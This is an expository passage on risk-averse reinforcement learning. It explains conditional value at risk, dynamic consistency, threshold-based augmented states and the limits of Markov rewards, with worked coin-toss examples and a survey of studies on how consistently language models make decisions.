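Thornley and colleagues trained their gridworld agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number, the reward, after each step it takes. A training program adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions, to collect more reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Trainers usually aim for the highest average total reward. If they instead want the agent to do well in bad runs, it can face the same conflict as the agent in Raiffa's rich tree, where the best plan at the start includes a choice that the agent would reject if it judged that choice afresh.

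### Solving a problem backward

The standard model of these problems is the Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the agent's present state and action. If the aim is the highest average total, the agent can find the value V of each state with the Bellman recursion:

V(state) = the highest value, over all actions, of [average reward now + average V(next state)]

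This is a form of backward induction, and it works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The rewards the agent has already earned add the same amount to every option, so it can ignore them and still choose well.

### The worst half of all runs

Trainers who worry about bad runs can maximize the average over the worst half of runs, or over some other fraction. Researchers call this kind of objective conditional value at risk, or average value at risk. Like the squaring rule, it is rank-dependent. With a half, the weight r(p) on each gain is 2p − 1 if the probability p of doing at least that well is above one half, and zero otherwise.

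Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a reward of 0 or 10. The agent then chooses between a safe reward of 4 and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 12. Each plan leads to four equally likely totals.

| After 0 | After 10 | Totals | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 4, 4, 14, 14 | 4 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0, 12, 14, 14 | 6 |
| Safe | Gamble | 4, 4, 10, 22 | 4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 10, 12, 22 | 5 |

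The best plan is to gamble after 0 and play safe after 10. The worst half is then exactly the runs in which the coin gave 0, so the agent needs the highest average in those runs. Gambling gives an average of 6 there, while playing safe gives 4. If the agent also gambled after 10, a loss would leave a total of 10, which would fall into the worst half and lower its average from 6 to 5.

If the coin gives 0 and the agent applies the same objective to what remains, the worst half of the gamble is a reward of 0, so the agent takes the safe 4. It also plays safe after 10, as it had planned. An agent that re-evaluates at each node therefore always plays safe, which is worth 4 by the standard it started with. A naive chooser does this without expecting to. A sophisticated chooser foresees it and would give up as much as 2 units of reward to bind itself to the better plan. A resolute chooser follows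 the better plan without giving up any reward, and so gets 6 by the same standard.

The agent's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, but it violates independence. The agent prefers a sure 4 to the gamble, but it prefers an even chance of the gamble or 14 to an even chance of 4 or 14.

*Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2016) cites a result that helps explain the reversal. Maximising conditional value at risk is equivalent to maximising the average total against an imaginary adversary who has one budget for distorting probabilities over the whole episode. When the objective is the average of the worst half of runs, the adversary can at most double the probability of any run. Against the best plan, he makes the coin give 0 every time, which uses up his budget and leaves the later gamble fair. If the agent re-evaluates after the toss, it in effect gives him a new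 budget, which he uses to make the gamble lose. The resolute agent, like Machina's, counts the risk it has already borne.

### A threshold and a running total

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, show how to solve such problems backward after all. They write about costs, but the method works for rewards too. Take any threshold s, and let a run's shortfall be the amount by which its total falls below s, or zero if it doesn't. The average of the worst half is then the highest value, over all thresholds, of:

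s − 2 × (average shortfall below s)

The agent can therefore find the plan with the smallest average shortfall for each threshold, and then pick the threshold that gives the best result. For the coin tree, this gives:

| Threshold | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average shortfall | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Threshold minus twice the shortfall | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

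Any threshold from 12 to 14 gives the best result, so we can use 12. The agent keeps a running total and tries to reduce its average shortfall from the threshold. After a reward of 0, it is 12 short. The safe reward would leave it 8 short, while the gamble would leave it either 12 short or not short at all, an average of 6, so it gambles. After a reward of 10, it is only 2 short. The safe reward covers this, while the gamble would leave it 2 short half the time, so it plays safe. The agent has carried out the best plan one step at a time. The only fact about the past it needed was its distance from the threshold, so its augmented state consists of that number and its present situation.

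Minimising the shortfall below 12 is the same as maximising expected utility, where utility equals the total up to 12 and stays at 12 above that. So within this tree, the agent acts on a fixed ranking of totals that satisfies independence.

But the threshold of 12 comes from the whole tree. If the agent faces only the choice between 4 and the gamble, the best threshold is 4, and it takes the 4. In both cases it has earned nothing so far and has the same two options. It chooses differently because of what it could have had if the coin had given 10.

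Bäuerle and Ott point out that one could instead treat the threshold as the agent's attitude to risk. An agent that always uses a threshold of 12 keeps to its plans and ignores events that can no longer happen. In the coin tree, it behaves like the worst-half agent. But it also gambles when the choice between 4 and the gamble is its whole problem, and the worst half of its results is then 0. Fixing the threshold therefore restores separability, but the agent no longer maximises the average of the worst half of its results in every problem.

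Resoluteness also looks less attractive because the worst-half objective ignores the better half of runs, so a plan can waste reward there and still count as best. In one of Bäuerle and Ott's examples, the agent's first move loses nothing, but half the time it leads to a state where the agent loses 1. Otherwise the agent returns to where it started and chooses between another move that loses nothing and one that loses 0.5. Losing the 0.5 achieves nothing, but it happens only in the better half of runs, so a plan that includes it ties for best. If the agent re-evaluates at that point, it avoids the loss, so re-evaluation helps here, although it does harm in the coin tree. Trainers could prevent the waste by breaking such ties in favour of the plan with the higher overall average.

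The method can also take a lot of computation. Evaluating a single threshold requires solving an entire decision problem, and the best threshold may be hard to find. In the coin tree, every threshold from 4 to 8 gives a result of 4, so a search that starts there and moves only when a small step improves the result never reaches 12.

Researchers have used augmented states for related objectives. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) adds a running target to the state for an objective that depends on the probability of reaching a given total. *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2024) surveys a wider family of objectives, including conditional value at risk and the entropic risk measure, which corresponds to an exponential utility function. Without discounting, an agent with exponential utility doesn't need a running total,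 because its past earnings multiply the value of every option by the same factor.

### Scoring policies or backing up values

A training program can optimize the worst-half objective by scoring whole policies. It runs a policy many times, sorts the runs by their totals, averages the lower half, and keeps changes to the policy that raise this average. In the coin tree, this selects the plan worth 6 if the agent can observe whether the coin gave 0 or 10. Otherwise the agent has to make the same choice in both cases, and it learns to gamble because always gambling scores 5 and always playing safe scores 4.

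The program can instead back up values, estimating each state's value from the states that follow it, as the Bellman recursion does. Ruszczyński (2009), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, derives equations of this kind for what he calls Markov risk measures. If each backup averages the worst half of what can happen next, the coin tree has a value of 4 after 0 and 14 after 10. The worst half of these is 4, and the agent always plays safe.

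This agent is dynamically consistent. It never plans to gamble after 0, because it values that plan at 0 from the start. It has given up reduction, like the agent who follows Segal's approach to Allais's lotteries.

Taking the worst half at every step can make an agent extremely cautious. If an episode consists of ten fair coin tosses, the value comes entirely from the single worst run out of 1,024. But it can also make an agent reckless. In another of Bäuerle and Ott's examples, a gambler starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning. Before each game she stakes any whole number of her units, which she either gains or loses. Taking the worst half at every step leads her to stake everything each time, so she ends with 160 units about a third of the time and otherwise with nothing. Bäuerle and Ott computed the best policies for several fractions of the worst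 runs and simulated each policy 100,000 times. The best policy for roughly the worst half of runs averaged 12.31 units in those runs, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for always staking everything.

An agent that backs up the worst-half average after each game stakes everything. Losses make up 20 of the 50 percentage points in the worst half of a single game's outcomes, so the agent still wins 60% of the time in that half and gains an average of 0.2 units per unit staked. It therefore values its plan at 5 × 1.2⁵, or about 12.4. But it loses everything in 67% of runs, so the worst half of its runs averages 0. The agent accepts the risk in each game separately and never adds up the chance of ruin over all five.

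The difference between these results does not come from working backward as such.

| Training method | After 0 | After 10 | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score whole policies, coin visible | Gamble | Safe | 6 |
| Score whole policies, coin hidden | Gamble | Gamble | 5 |
| Back up the worst half at each step | Safe | Safe | 4 |
| Back up the shortfall below 12, with a running total | Gamble | Safe | 6 |

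An agent trained by scoring whole policies acts like a resolute chooser, but it may not have resolved to follow a plan. It may follow its learned policy without comparing its options again after the toss. If it does replan during the episode using the worst-half objective, it will switch to the safe reward, regardless of the training method.

We can distinguish resoluteness from habit by offering the choice between 4 and the gamble as a new problem. A resolute chooser takes the 4. A trained agent does so only if it can tell the new problem from the coin tree and has learned how to handle both. If it can't tell them apart, it gambles in both, which satisfies separability but does badly on the worst-half objective in the new problem.

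Hammond asked where an agent's decision tree begins if the past can matter. For an agent trained on whole episodes, it begins where the trainers start the episode. Suppose they end one episode with the coin toss and start another with the choice that follows. Scoring whole policies would then teach the agent to play safe, even though its rewards and options are unchanged. Later training on shorter episodes could therefore undo a plan that earlier training had taught.

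### The smallest record

The threshold agent needed only one number from its past. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how to find the smallest record that lets an agent with history-dependent preferences solve its problem backward. One of his examples is a consumer who enjoys consumption less if she is used to having a lot. Her preferences seem to depend on everything she has ever consumed, but a single number, her habit stock, can be enough:

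new habit stock = α × old habit stock + (1 − α) × latest consumption

Here α, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly her habits change. Two people with very different pasts but the same habit stock evaluate any future the same way.

In general, Haskell lets two histories share a record if they pass three tests:

1. The agent is in the same physical state after both.
2. It is indifferent between the two histories when the same plan follows each, whatever that plan is.
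3. Both tests still hold after the same further step is added to each history, and so on to the end.

He proves that any other adequate record contains at least as much information as a record defined in this way. If the agent's options also depend only on the record, and some technical conditions hold, a version of the Bellman recursion finds a policy that no policy using the full history can beat. If the options depend on other past facts, the agent has to record those too.

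By these tests, an agent with a threshold of 12 can ignore the difference between totals of 12 and 15 as long as rewards are never negative, because it has no shortfall at either total and can't develop one later. It therefore needs to remember its total only up to 12.

Haskell assumes a complete ranking rather than deriving it from consistent behaviour. His first axiom requires the agent to have a complete and transitive ranking of every combination of a history and a plan for the future. For instance, the agent must be able to compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one. Another axiom, dynamic consistency, requires that if the agent likes one continuation at least as much as another after every possible next event, then beforehand it also likes the plan containing the first at least as much as the plan containing the second.

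The worst-half agent that re-evaluates at each node violates this consistency axiom. It prefers to play safe after 0 and after 10, but at the start it prefers the plan that gambles after 0. A longer record wouldn't help, because the agent already knows whether the coin gave 0 or 10. To make the agent consistent, one has to change what it prefers after 0, as the threshold does.

The completeness axiom affects which record counts as smallest. Suppose two agents, Clara and Dora, make the same choices in every situation. Clara doesn't care how a coin landed last year. Dora would rather it had landed heads, but how it landed doesn't affect what she can do now or how she compares her options. Clara's record can leave out the coin, but Dora's has to include it because she is not indifferent between the two histories. Haskell's record is therefore the smallest that preserves the agent's whole ranking,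 and a smaller one may be enough to predict its choices. Wentworth's traveller, who came to New York by different routes, could leave such histories unranked without changing any of her choices.

Haskell's histories also include only what happened, so they leave out what Machina's agent would have received on a missed branch, which its preferences depend on. The threshold in the coin tree also depends on a missed branch. Once someone has fixed it at 12, the agent needs only a record of its actual rewards, but those rewards don't explain why the threshold is 12 and not 4.

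### What a reward can express

Trainers usually express what they want through rewards instead of giving the agent a ranking. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

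In one of their examples, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and every policy is acceptable except taking the second action in both. No Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse, because if switching to the second action in either state alone loses nothing, switching in both loses nothing either. A reward can make the fourth policy worse only by making some acceptable policies better than others.

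*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another example. An agent alternates between two states for ever and chooses between the same two actions, a and b, in each. We want it to use different actions in the two states, and we don't mind which goes where. With a Markov reward, a policy's value is the sum of what it earns in each state, so:

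value(a, b) + value(b, a) = value(a, a) + value(b, b)

Both mixed policies therefore can't be better than both uniform ones. Machina's mother ranks her four plans for the treat in the same way.

A short memory solves the problem for the alternating agent. If its state includes its last action, the trainers can reward it whenever its next action is different. A reward machine, which updates a small memory as events occur and lets the reward depend on that memory, can express the same ordering. Memory doesn't solve the problem for the mother, because her coin lands only once, while the alternating agent visits both states in a single run. A record of what happened therefore doesn't show what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

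*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences between probability distributions over histories. If these preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity, a utility function over histories represents them. One can then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. For the agent with a threshold of 12, the reward is 10 for the coin's 10 and only 2 for a safe 4 that follows. In general, calculating this reward requires a complete memory of the past.

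A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step before two futures must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ, which may depend on the step but not on the futures. The threshold agent violates this axiom. Suppose the step gives a reward of 10. Future rewards of 4 and 0 differ in utility by 4 without the step and by 2 with it, so the factor would have to be 1/2. Future rewards of 12 and 4 differ by 8 without the step and by 0 with it, so the factor would have to be 0. The agent has a utility function over totals, but no Markov reward expresses it unless the state includes the running total.

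The worst-half agent violates independence, so no utility function over histories has an expected value that ranks all lotteries as the agent does. In any particular tree, though, the agent's best plan maximizes the expected value of some utility function over histories.

Abel and colleagues allow a designer to leave some pairs of policies unranked. But a reward function assigns a value to every policy, so the agent's objective ranks or ties those pairs too. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that being indifferent is not the same as having no preference, and mention that other axiom systems do without completeness, though their own result assumes it.

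Markov rewards are still useful despite these limits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that they have been popular less for what they can express than for how easy they are to compute with, since they suit dynamic programming and many existing algorithms. A more elaborate language is also not always more expressive. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* shows that linear temporal logic, which describes tasks by conditions such as "eventually reach this state", can express the ordering of the alternating agent's policies but not some other orderings that Markov rewards can.

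### Language models and staged choices

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given language models a staged lottery like Raiffa's urn and compared their commitments before the draw with their choices after it. A little-known test of this kind may exist. The closest work is about simpler kinds of consistency.

*Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models reverse a decision over several turns of a conversation. Carrying a record of the model's earlier state into later turns reduced the rate of reversals by 82% across 12 newer models, and six of them never reversed. With such a record, 19 older models reversed at rates from 1% to 85%. One suggested cause is training that rewards "improved" answers, which may teach a model to revise its earlier decisions.

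This resembles adding a record of the plan to the agent's state, but the test can't show whether a model is resolute. A model may repeat its earlier answer only because that answer is in its input. A test of resoluteness would need a chance event between the plan and the choice, and a model that would choose differently if it faced the later choice as a new problem.

Other studies test models' attitudes to risk in single choices. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) repeatedly gave models the same situations in drone navigation, clinical triage and financial investment. Most models assessed the risks and chose in much the same way each time, though Grok 4's decisions varied more. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering were generally more consistent than conversational ones. Their choices also changed less when they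 had to judge a gamble from sampled outcomes instead of stated probabilities. A model with a stable attitude to risk could still abandon its plans, as the agent with the squaring rule does.

A language model might also change its plan for reasons unrelated to risk. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) proposes that a model's plan shifts while it writes because its own earlier output becomes part of its context, and that the shifts become smaller as this output accumulates. An experimenter who saw a model abandon a plan after a coin toss would have to check whether it also did so without one.

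The coin tree would suit such an experiment. The experimenter could ask the model to commit to a policy before the toss in one group of runs, to choose after the coin gives 0 in another, and to choose between 4 and the gamble as a new problem in a third. Cubitt and colleagues needed a new subject for every decision, but here the experimenter could reuse the same model because each run can begin with an empty context. But a model that maximises its average reward would gamble in all three groups, so the experiment would be informative only for models whose choices between lotteries violate independence.
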